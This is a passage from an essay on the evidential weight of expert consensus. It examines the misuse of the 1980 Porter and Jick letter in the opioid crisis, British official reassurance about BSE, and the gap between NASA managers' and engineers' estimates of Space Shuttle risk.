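A patient with chronic back pain may take opioids at home every day for months without supervision. Whether a year of this would addict one patient in ten or one in a thousand, staff who saw hospital patients for a few days would have recorded about the same number of cases. The letter therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 between these two rates, so it was almost no evidence about the risk of long treatment at home.

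Porter and Jick may well have been right about the patients they studied. *Postoperative opioid use in Norway* used national records for 2010 to 2019 and found that only 0.4 per cent of surgical patients who had not taken opioids in the previous year became long-term users. Long-term use is not the same as addiction, and Larach, Kertai and Bruehl (2026) say in *Short-term incidence of opioid misuse-related behaviour after elective surgery* that rigorous evidence on misuse after operations is still limited. But the Norwegian figure gives no reason to think that a few days of treatment often leads to problems.

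### Six hundred citations

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald, Juurlink and two colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the letter up to the end of March 2017. Two reviewers independently classified how each citing paper portrayed the letter's conclusions and checked whether the paper mentioned that the patients were in hospital.

Of the 608 papers, 439 (72.2 per cent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8 per cent) did not say that the patients were in hospital. For comparison, Leung and colleagues looked up 11 other letters from the same issue of the journal and the four issues on either side, and found a median of 11 citations.

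Some authors misrepresented Porter and Jick far more seriously than by omitting that the patients were in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives examples from the study's appendix. A 1994 paper assumed that the patients had cancer, and a 1998 paper stated that pain patients without a history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". A 2001 paper criticised doctors for ignoring "solid data" in favour of anecdote. A later review article, *The opioid epidemic*, places the four cases of addiction after the patients had left hospital, a period Porter and Jick did not cover.

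An author who saw respected colleagues citing the letter had little reason to look it up, so the claim could spread as an information cascade. According to Rutgers, the journalist Sam Quinones found that the journal's archive had lacked the letter's full text for at least ten years, which made it harder to check.

### Other small studies

The claim also rested on a 1986 report by the pain specialists Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley on 38 patients who had taken opioids for long periods, two of whom had misused them. Other papers have cited the report more than 500 times, according to *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research*. Unlike the letter, the report concerned long-term treatment. But two patients out of 38 is 5 per cent, and with so few patients the true rate could easily have been anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 18 per cent.

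In 1989 David Weissman and David Haddox introduced another influential idea, based on a single patient who appeared addicted but, in their view, was seeking relief from undertreated pain. They called this *pseudoaddiction*, and the remedy was more opioids. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the concept by 2014, none of which had tested it empirically.

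Some patients who ask for more drugs surely are in pain. But a doctor who accepted the idea could take almost any sign of addiction as a sign of undertreatment, and would then report few cases of addiction, however many there were.

### From journals to prescriptions

Purdue Pharma had the most to gain from the claim. It sold MS Contin, a slow-release form of morphine, but the patents were going to expire. According to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, that prospect led the company to develop OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, approved OxyContin in 1995. The label said that slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. In 2025 HHS, the federal health department, acknowledged that the original application contained no study data to support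 long-term use in many of the groups that later received the drug.

Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents that had become public through lawsuits against opioid companies. They found 3,666 that cited one or more of 15 scientific articles, including Porter and Jick's 1980 letter. One was a template that Purdue gave its sales staff for answering doctors who worried about addiction. It cited the letter and misstated how long the patients had been treated. An application to the FDA for another opioid, Roxicodone, listed the letter among its references without discussing it.

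The articles also appeared in textbooks, professional guidelines and courses for doctors, many of which opioid companies had helped to fund. Organisations with no obvious stake then repeated the claims. In 2014, for instance, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid disorder.

By 1997, Purdue's promotional material was putting the risk of addiction at less than 1 per cent, according to ProMarket. The company sent a promotional video to 15,000 doctors, according to CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?* *Harmful Marketing* reports that it increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and paid annual bonuses of up to $240,000. Sales of OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to Van Zee's *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*.

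In 1996 the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society issued a joint statement supporting opioids for chronic pain. Many states then removed penalties for prescribing them at high doses or for long periods, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*.

Many of the experts had financial ties to the industry. Gupta and colleagues list six researchers, including Portenoy, who had leading roles in writing the 15 articles and at some point consulted for, advised or took grants from opioid companies. One of them, Lynn Webster, was president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine in 2013 while also promoting the views of the manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Curtis Wright, who played an important part in the FDA's approval of OxyContin, later took a job at Purdue. The researchers may have been sincere, and Gupta and colleagues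 could not always establish whether the money came before or after the articles. But, as in Miller's passive-smoking example, a shared financial interest could explain the agreement just as well as knowledge could.

Jick said in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* that no drug company had ever contacted him about the letter, and that he would not have published it if he had known what would follow. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

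Regulators were slow to get better evidence. When the FDA revised OxyContin's label in 2001, it still described addiction as reportedly rare in properly managed patients, while admitting that nobody had the data to say how often it happened. McAninch (2025) explains in *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape* that the agency could not require companies to carry out safety studies on drugs already on sale until Congress changed the law in 2007. In 2012 the FDA concluded from a review that too little was known about the risks of long-term use, and the next year it ordered companies to study them. It discussed the main results in public in May 2025, thirty years after approving OxyContin.

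### How common addiction is

The first of those studies followed two groups of roughly a thousand patients each who had recently begun long-term treatment. Interviewers assessed them for opioid use disorder, the current diagnosis for what most people call addiction. FDA (2025) reports that over twelve months, 5.8 per cent of one group and 3.4 per cent of the other developed a moderate or severe disorder. When researchers left out most symptoms that patients attributed to pain, the figures fell to 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. About 22 per cent misused their drugs, for example by taking more than prescribed, and 9 per cent took them for a non-medical purpose such as getting high.

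The FDA's advisers disagreed about which definition to prefer. According to the *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025), several favoured the standard definition, and some thought the pain-adjusted figure might be too low. Some also thought the study's definition of misuse might exaggerate the problem.

The second study used the records of 220,249 patients and found that between 1.5 and 4 per cent had an opioid overdose within five years, depending on where they were insured. About one in six first overdoses was fatal. However, the researchers lost track of about 80 per cent of the patients, and they could not always tell whether an overdose involved the prescribed drug or a drug such as heroin.

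Earlier estimates vary far more. *Chronic pain and opioid misuse* (Voon, Karamouzian and Kerr, 2017) gathered the existing reviews, including those led by Meredith Noble, Silvia Minozzi and Kevin Vowles. The largest recent review, *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (Thomas and colleagues, 2024), covers 148 studies and more than 4.3 million patients.

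| Source | Patients | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Jick, 1980 | In hospital, at least one dose | Documented addiction | 0.03% |
| Noble, 2008 | Chronic pain, at least six months of opioids | Addiction | 0.05% |
| Minozzi, 2012 | Acute or chronic pain | Dependence, new cases | 0.5% (median) |
| Minozzi, 2012 | Acute or chronic pain | Dependence, existing cases | 4.5% (median) |
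| Vowles, 2015 | Chronic pain | Addiction | 8–12% |
| Thomas, 2024 | Chronic pain | Dependence or opioid use disorder | 9.3% |
| FDA, 2025 | New long-term users, over 12 months | Opioid use disorder, pain-adjusted | 1.4–1.6% |
| FDA, 2025 | New long-term users, over 12 months | Opioid use disorder, standard | 3.4–5.8% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from studies counting different things. Some count people who become addicted during the study, and others everyone who is addicted at the time. Some definitions of dependence include tolerance and withdrawal, which patients can develop by taking a drug exactly as instructed. Many studies excluded people with a history of addiction, who are at the highest risk, and in many, patients dropped out. In the review by Thomas and colleagues, differences between the studies, rather than chance, account for almost all the variation in results,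 so the average of 9.3 per cent doesn't describe any particular group of patients very well.

Some researchers still think the risk is low. Nadeau, Wu and Lawhern (2021), in *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, estimate that the prevalence of opioid use disorder associated with prescriptions is probably less than 3 per cent. They point out that the studies in Vowles's review gave rates of addiction from 0.7 to 34.1 per cent, and that a patient who takes an extra pill on a bad day can count as misusing the drug. These are reasonable objections to the high estimates, but they do not show that the old claim was right. The lowest figure in the FDA's study is about forty times Porter and Jick's rate, and it covers only one year.

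A risk that is low for each patient can still cause many deaths across a country. Nadeau and colleagues estimate that high doses of opioids kill about one patient in 400 each year, a risk that a person in severe pain might reasonably accept. They calculate that if ten million Americans needed such doses, 25,000 would die each year.

### How much the letter mattered

Juurlink calls the letter's role "difficult to overstate". Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on medical care, and see it more as a symbol of how drug companies and others used weak evidence. The citation study cannot settle this disagreement because Leung and colleagues counted papers and did not measure prescriptions.

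The timing supports Becker and Fiellin's account. Jick recalls that the letter was almost inconsequential when it came out. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale. This suggests that marketing made the letter famous at least as much as the letter helped the marketing.

A few states required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special triplicate forms, and Purdue's own research found that the forms put doctors off prescribing them. Economists led by Abby Alpert found that overdose deaths later grew more slowly in those states than elsewhere. They concluded that OxyContin's launch and marketing played a leading part in the rise in overdose deaths, according to *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*. Doctors in every state could read the same journals, so the literature alone cannot explain the difference between states.

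Doctors also had a good reason to want the claim to be true, because many patients in serious pain were getting too little help, and some still are. McAninch notes that when the authorities later discouraged prescribing, some institutions treated guidelines as hard limits, and doctors cut patients off abruptly or dismissed them. The FDA warns that stopping opioids suddenly has led to uncontrolled pain and suicide. Exaggerating the danger of opioids can therefore harm patients too.

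Not all the later deaths can be blamed on prescriptions, either. Leung and colleagues cite more than 183,000 deaths from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015, but heroin and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, now account for most opioid deaths. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* argues that the surge in prescribing laid the foundation for the later epidemic. Nadeau and colleagues reply that the crisis now mostly involves street drugs and that restricting treatment will not end it. Both could be right, because people who first became addicted to pills may have later moved on to other drugs. But the death toll is a poor measure of how often pain patients become addicted, because some of the people who died had never had a prescription.

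### What the agreement was worth

So far as the 439 papers that cited the letter approvingly relied on it, together they provided no more evidence than the letter itself. The letter provided almost no evidence about the risk from months of treatment at home, so an outsider who had read all 439 papers should have kept her original estimate of that risk. If each paper had instead contained even slight independent evidence of a small risk, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they would have favoured a small risk by more than a billion billion to one.

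She would not have needed medical training to find this out, because anyone who obtained the letter could see that it was about hospital patients and did not cover long treatment.

Some of the writers had treated many pain patients, and that experience could have made their agreement stronger evidence than the letter. But the experience would have added little if they had not followed up with patients systematically, or if they had learned to see signs of addiction as undertreated pain.

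## Mad cow disease and the British government

In November 1986 government vets in Surrey identified a new brain disease in cattle. Sick animals became nervous, staggered and eventually could not stand. Under a microscope, their brains were full of tiny holes. The vets named the disease *bovine spongiform encephalopathy* (BSE), and the newspapers called it mad cow disease. For most of the next ten years British ministers, their officials and most of their scientific advisers agreed that BSE was very unlikely to harm people. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people, all fairly young, had probably caught a fatal disease from it.

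Most scientists think the infectious agent is a *prion*, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins misfold too. Prions also cause scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. The form of CJD that people caught from cattle, *variant CJD* or vCJD, usually begins with depression or anxiety. Patients then lose their balance and their memory. There is no cure, and most patients die within about a year and a half.

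Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the three-member public inquiry into the government's actions. In its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, published in October 2000, the BSE Inquiry traced the epidemic to feeding cattle the remains of other animals. Processing plants turned carcasses into a protein powder called meat and bone meal. Powder made from infected carcasses passed the disease to cattle that ate it, and the remains of those cattle then went into more feed.

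### Why the lack of human cases proved little

Prion diseases have a long *latency* (the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm). Cattle typically fall ill about five years after infection. In the 1980s, the best evidence about latency in humans came from kuru, a prion disease that the Fore people of Papua New Guinea had spread by eating their dead at funerals. They stopped the practice around 1960, but people who had taken part as children were still falling ill decades later.

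In early 1989 nobody was known to have caught BSE. Suppose an outsider thought that, if BSE could infect people, there was a 5 per cent chance that someone would already be visibly ill. The lack of cases was then certain if BSE could not infect people and 95 per cent likely if it could. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so the lack of cases was very weak evidence that BSE was harmless to people.

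The first vCJD patients fell ill in the mid-1990s. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, according to *Prion Diseases*. If the disease had taken only weeks to appear, ministers would have discovered their mistake sooner instead of repeating it for years.

### The Southwood Working Party

Officials worried from early on that the disease might affect human health, and by 24 February 1988 ministers knew that some civil servants suspected a link. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, advised ministers to consult outside experts, and in April they appointed a working party of four under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. The others were a virologist, a neurologist and a retired veterinary scientist. According to The Scientist, none of them had active research experience of spongiform diseases, so they relied heavily on the few specialists who had it and on the agriculture ministry's vets.

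The Southwood Working Party met in June 1988 and quickly advised the government to keep visibly sick cattle out of human food. Until that August, farmers could legally sell these animals for food. The BSE Inquiry thought ministers sometimes waited for outside advice on matters they could have settled faster themselves, and this looks like a good example.

In February 1989 the working party reported that the risk to people appeared "remote". It reasoned that BSE was probably scrapie, a sheep disease, in a new host, because cattle feed had contained the remains of sheep. Scrapie had been in Britain for more than 200 years, and there was no evidence that anyone had caught it. CJD was also about as common in Australia, which had no scrapie, as in Britain. The working party concluded that BSE would probably be harmless to people too, and that cattle would be a "dead-end host" that did not pass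 the disease on to other species.

Two centuries is long enough to reveal even a very slow disease, so there was good evidence that scrapie did not infect people. But that evidence applied to BSE only if BSE behaved like scrapie, which nobody had shown. Prions can change which species they infect after passing through a new host, so BSE could have been dangerous even if it had started as scrapie. The Inquiry later concluded that BSE had probably come from a different source, perhaps a mutation in a single animal in the 1970s.

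Some invented figures show how much depended on this assumption. Suppose the working party was 80 per cent sure that BSE behaved like scrapie and so would not infect people, and thought that otherwise it was as likely as not to infect them. The chance of human infection would then be 10 per cent, which few people would call remote. For the chance to be 1 per cent, the members would have had to be 98 per cent sure that BSE behaved like scrapie.

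The working party also did not know how much infected tissue it took to cause disease, or whether cows could infect one another. Nobody could count the infected cattle that still looked healthy, which people were continuing to eat. The working party forecast that the epidemic would total about 17,000 to 20,000 cattle. Farmers had reported more cases than that by the end of 1990, and the eventual total was over 170,000. The error was an early sign that the experts understood the disease less well than their report suggested, although it did not directly concern human health.

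Southwood and his colleagues acknowledged their uncertainty. They wrote that complete reassurance might not be possible for a decade or more, and warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong. They also advised makers of baby food not to use certain cattle organs. This was sensible, but it was hard to see why organs unsuitable for babies should be suitable for older children.

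### From "remote" to "safe"

The wording began to change on the day the report came out, when Lord Fanshawe asked the government in the House of Lords what the working party had concluded. Baroness Trumpington's answer for the agriculture ministry is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. She began accurately, saying that the risk "appears remote". She then said that the implications would be "serious" if the working party was wrong, leaving out the word "extremely". A few paragraphs later she called the risk "very remote" and said the government was taking further precautions "as a matter of extreme prudence".

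Each change was small, and Trumpington did at least pass on the warning. Later speakers tended to leave it out.

| Date | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Southwood Working Party | The risk appears remote, but would be extremely serious if this is wrong |
| February 1989 | Government, in the House of Lords | The risk is very remote, but would be serious if this is wrong |
| May 1990 | Chief medical officer | Everyone can eat British beef safely, including children and hospital patients |
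| December 1995 | Prime minister | There is no scientific evidence that BSE can pass to people |
| March 1996 | Health secretary | The most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of CJD is exposure to BSE |

"Beef is safe" was more than an exaggeration of "the risk is remote". In November 1989 the government had banned brain, spinal cord, spleen and some other cattle organs from all human food, going further than Southwood had recommended. Scientists thought that these organs held nearly all the infection. An official could therefore believe that steak was safe even if BSE could infect people, though this was true only as long as slaughterhouses removed those organs.

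The public usually heard that beef was safe, but not that its safety depended on the precautions against BSE working. The BSE Inquiry found that some statements did not explain this. People took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all, which no scientific committee had ever established.

In 1990, an outsider could have found that the chief medical officer, the agriculture ministry and the committees that advised on human and animal medicines all agreed with the working party. But the medicines committees had considered the working party's comments before they concluded that any risk from medicines appeared remote. They knew about drug manufacture, which the working party did not. On whether BSE could infect people, though, they had the same comparison with scrapie, so their agreement on that point added very little evidence.

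### The cat

In May 1990, vets at Bristol University announced that a Siamese cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy. Nobody had seen such a disease in a cat before, although British cats had lived near sheep with scrapie for centuries. If the cat had caught it from pet food containing beef, then cattle were not a dead-end host, and BSE could infect at least one species that scrapie apparently did not.

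One cat did not prove that BSE behaved differently from scrapie. The cat might have had a rare disease that vets had missed until they began looking for it. But suppose that such a case was ten times as likely if BSE did not behave like scrapie. Someone who had been 80 per cent sure that it did should now have been only about 29 per cent sure. With the same invented figures as before, the chance that BSE could infect people would have risen from 10 to about 36 per cent.

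The official message did not change. Ministry vets said there was no evidence of a connection with BSE. Within days, Acheson declared beef safe for everyone, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Over the next few years, vets found the disease in dozens more cats, and in antelopes and big cats at zoos.

The Inquiry found that the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie was public, but that nobody told the public that a human risk now looked more likely. A newspaper reader could learn about the cat and, in the same week, hear the chief medical officer repeat what the government had said before the cat died. Officials would have repeated the message whether or not the cat had worried them, so the reader could infer almost nothing from it about whether the cat's death made a risk to humans more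 likely.

A few scientists took the new evidence more seriously. The best known, the microbiologist Richard Lacey of Leeds University, wanted the government to slaughter every herd with an infected animal and warned that a human epidemic could be enormous. A committee of MPs thought he seemed to have lost touch with the real world. Lacey was right that BSE could infect people, but he greatly overestimated how many would die.

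In a Commons debate in February 2001, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said the Inquiry had found that officials did not recognise that any view but their own might be valid, and that they tended to treat dissenting scientists with derision (Hansard, 2001). Brown was a Labour minister describing the failures of a Conservative government, but he kept carefully to the Inquiry's findings and refused several invitations to go further. The derision may have kept other doubters quiet, as fear for their careers may have silenced doubters at the IMF.

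### How reassurance weakened the precautions

The ban on cattle organs depended on thousands of slaughterhouse workers doing an unpleasant job carefully. They had to remove the whole spinal cord from each carcass, keep the banned organs separate, and stain them so that nobody could sell them as food. Many workers had heard ministers say that BSE was not a danger to people, and could reasonably conclude that the ban was only meant to reassure the public.

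In 1995 government inspectors began visiting slaughterhouses unannounced. They found that many were handling the banned organs badly and some were leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that had passed inspection. This mattered most for *mechanically recovered meat*, a paste that machines stripped from bones, including the spine, for use in cheap burgers and sausages. The government did not ban making it from cattle spines until December 1995.

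The BSE Inquiry concluded that the precautions were sensible but not always prompt or properly enforced, partly because so many people believed that BSE did not threaten human life. The government had never told those who had to carry out the rules that there might be a risk to people. Brown added that the government's desire to reduce regulation also made it harder to enforce the rules strictly.

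Officials said that beef was safe because of the precautions, but this assurance led people to neglect them. The scientific advisers could not easily correct this because, according to Brown, they did not always know what was happening in the slaughterhouses. They sometimes advised that the ban was enough to protect people when slaughterhouses were not following it.

The ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle had a similar weakness. Feed mills could still use meat and bone meal for pigs and poultry, and traces of it got into cattle feed made on the same equipment. Officials had assumed that such small amounts were harmless. Experiments later showed that one gram of infected brain was enough to give a calf BSE, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban caught the disease.

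### Belief and public statement

The Inquiry found that the government did not lie. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing what they saw as an alarmist overreaction. Asking them in private would therefore have revealed few doubts about the main claim. They did mask smaller matters, such as how the evidence had changed and how much depended on the slaughterhouses.

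Even so, the Inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake. According to Brown, Phillips described the campaign's aim as "sedation". Ministers had sometimes gone beyond what their officials advised them to say, and no one had planned what to do if a link with human disease appeared. When one did, the public felt betrayed and stopped trusting what the government said about risk. Other European countries banned British beef within days, and the government eventually destroyed millions of cattle.

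The agriculture ministry had a reason to reassure people, since its job was to support farmers as well as protect consumers. But the Inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. It thought that most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 deserved credit, though it found many individual shortcomings.

Some people thought the Inquiry far too lenient. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan publication, objected that an investigation costing £27 million had blamed no one and had not criticised the food industry. In the Commons, Eric Martlew asked why nobody was on trial, on behalf of constituents whose daughter Victoria had died of vCJD. Another MP, Ian Gibson, suggested that senior civil servants had pressed scientists to suppress data or interpret it to suit the government. Brown replied that the Inquiry had not found this. Gibson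 gave no examples in his question, so his suggestion is a weak reason to doubt an inquiry that had spent almost three years on the evidence.

Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who study science policy, argue more convincingly that the ministry's interests shaped what its advisers felt able to recommend. Southwood told a journalist in 1996 that his group had thought about a ban on cattle brains in food but had considered it "a no-goer", because the ministry already found their proposals revolutionary. Ministers treated the group's recommendations as a scientific verdict on which precautions were necessary, but if Southwood's recollection was accurate, the recommendations were based partly on a guess about what ministers would accept.

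This is consistent with the Inquiry's finding, because a ministry can influence its advisers without a policy of favouring farmers. But such influence makes the agreement between ministers and advisers weaker evidence that the risk was small. The government seems to have accepted some of the criticism, since in 2000 it gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, whose board meets in public.

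### The number of deaths

When the Inquiry reported, just over 80 people had died of vCJD or were thought to be dying of it, and nobody knew how many more would follow. Victims had been between 12 and 55 years old until doctors diagnosed a 74-year-old man that autumn, which raised fears that far more people were at risk. Earlier in 2000, epidemiologists including Roy Anderson, a government adviser, had calculated that the eventual total could be anywhere from 63 to 136,000.

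By 10 February 2025, Britain had recorded 178 cases of variant CJD, according to the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (2025). Doctors had confirmed 123 of them by examining brain tissue and classed the other 55 as probable. All the known patients had died, none of them after 2017. The ordinary form of CJD, which has no known cause, has killed 2,864 people in Britain since 1990, about 16 times as many.

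The epidemiologists' figure of 136,000 deaths was the highest toll consistent with the data at the time, not a prediction. Their range was wide because they did not know how long the disease took to appear. A few dozen deaths by 2000 could have been most of a small epidemic with a short latency or the very beginning of a large one with a long latency. As the years passed without a surge, the same kind of model gave much lower upper limits, which were in the hundreds by 2003. The final count is within the original range, though people who remember only the top figure might understandably think that the scientists had raised a false alarm.

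The precautions helped keep the number of deaths low, because even a badly enforced ban kept a lot of infected tissue out of food. But they came too late to be the main explanation. Anderson and his colleagues estimated that people had eaten meat from more than 400,000 infected cattle before the ban on organs began in November 1989. Most of those animals were young and probably carried little infection, but if BSE had infected people easily, that exposure should have killed many more than 178. Nobody knew in 1989 that people were hard to infect.

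### Silent infection

Some infected people may have no symptoms. Abnormal prion protein builds up in the appendix, tonsils and spleen before it reaches the brain, and researchers have found it in appendices removed up to two years before the patients fell ill. Surgeons remove thousands of appendices every year and hospitals keep samples, so researchers could test these samples to estimate how many people carry the protein.

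The first survey found three positive samples, or about one person in 4,000. *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD* reports that the second survey found 16 in a larger collection, or about one in 2,000. If one Briton in 2,000 is infected, that is about 30,000 people, well over a hundred for each person who has died of variant CJD.

Researchers then tested samples from people who should not have been exposed to BSE. Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, covering samples taken before 1980 and samples from people born in 1996 or later. If the protein came from eating infected beef, almost none of these samples should have contained it. According to *Variant CJD*, seven of the 29,516 samples were positive, two from the earlier group and five from the later one. This rate, about one in 4,200,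 is not statistically different from the second survey's.

Gill and colleagues suggest that people may have been exposed to BSE for longer than previously thought. Alternatively, a small number of people may have the abnormal protein for reasons unrelated to BSE, in which case the surveys would be weak evidence of how many people were infected by beef. Positive samples were only about twice as common in people thought to be at risk as in those thought not to be, and that difference could be due to chance. The figure of 30,000 is therefore closer to an upper estimate than to a count of infected people.

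At one point in the prion protein gene, people inherit one of two versions, M or V, from each parent. About 40 per cent of Britons have two copies of M, as did every recorded vCJD patient but one, according to *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation*. The exception, who had one of each, was the last case reported in Britain. Some researchers feared that this patient was the start of a second wave among people whose genes delay the disease. The fear has some basis in kuru, which tended to appear later in people with one copy of each version.

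No such wave has appeared. That is better evidence than the lack of cases was in 1989, because more than thirty years have passed since most people were exposed. But some kuru patients fell ill after longer than that. People can also pass vCJD on before they have symptoms, and some patients caught it from blood transfusions. For this reason, UKHSA still monitors people who received blood from donors who later developed the disease, according to its *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) surveillance update 2024*.

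### In what sense the consensus was wrong

The consensus was false if it meant that BSE would not infect people. It was more defensible if it meant that infection appeared unlikely on the evidence of February 1989, though it depended on a comparison that nobody had tested. One bad outcome cannot show that a low probability was wrong, and Southwood never gave a number that anyone could check. Those who kept calling the risk remote after 1990 are harder to defend, because they had received evidence against the comparison and did not visibly lower their confidence in it.

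Many people took "beef is safe" as a claim about their own risk, and in that sense it turned out to be nearly right. Britain had about 57 million people at the time, so 178 deaths is roughly one in 320,000. Many people knowingly accept much larger risks to have a meal or drive to the shops.

That still would not have justified careless enforcement. Suppose ministers in 1989 had put the chance of human infection at 1 per cent and thought it would kill 100,000 people if it happened. The expected toll would have been 1,000 deaths, easily enough to justify checking that slaughterhouses were removing spinal cords. Like the IMF before 2008, the government treated a low probability as a reason not to prepare, although its advisers had told it how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

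No one in the government could have known that the risk to each person would be so low. The officials who believed beef was safe mostly believed it because they thought BSE could not infect people, or that slaughterhouses were obeying the rules, and both beliefs were wrong. The death toll stayed low mainly because BSE does not infect people easily. According to Miller, the officials who told people they would probably not be harmed were lucky.

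## The Space Shuttle: managers and engineers

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The managers who approved launches at NASA, the US space agency, agreed that the Shuttle was very safe, but many of the engineers who worked on it did not. In the BSE case, by contrast, British ministers and most of their scientific advisers had shared the same mistaken view.

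The physicist Richard Feynman was a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

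### Where the figures came from

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, because new rockets often fail in their first few flights. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle launch used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

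NASA officials rejected this base rate because those rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote in 1985, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but NASA's engineers judged the risk to be far higher than the officials did.

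For the Shuttle's main engines, managers again put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the engines and boosters, said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. They knew the engines as well as anyone, so people who worked closely with the hardware were not always pessimistic about it, at least when they worked for the company that sold it.

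Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

### Two losses in 135 flights

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss would have been about 0.13 per cent (1 − 0.99999^135).

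| Risk on each flight | Chance of at least one loss | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | less than 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 24% |
| 1 in 10 | over 99.99% | 0.007% |

Two losses are more than 250,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The observed rate is about 1 in 68, but two accidents are too few for a precise estimate. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record is compatible with an average risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20.

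Feynman collected some of these estimates after the accident, when engineers had strong reason to be pessimistic. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test. NASA had redesigned the booster joint by then, but one of those flights still ended in a loss. That outcome is over 300 times as probable if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

### NASA's estimates in hindsight

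In 2011 NASA's safety analysts used what they had learned from thirty years of flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. According to collectSPACE, they put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives NASA's retrospective figure for the first flight as 1 in 12.

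At a risk of 1 in 9 or 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in its first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none at that risk is about a quarter, so NASA was not remarkably lucky.

If these estimates are roughly right, the engineers who said 1 in 100 also underestimated the risk, by a factor of about ten. An outsider who trusted them over the managers would have been much closer to the truth, but would still have thought the Shuttle far safer than it was.

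More careful analysis would have helped only partly, because analysts can't account for kinds of failure they don't know about or don't take seriously. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study would have found at the time. By their figures, such a study would have put it at roughly 1 in 50. The earlier predictions they list range from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

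The Shuttle also did not become much safer with practice. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after NASA had learned its causes from the two accidents.

### How damage became a safety margin

Workers assembled each booster from segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. But in 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. According to the Presidential Commission, a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A memo he drafted the following January warned of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, did not think the test results proved there was a serious problem.

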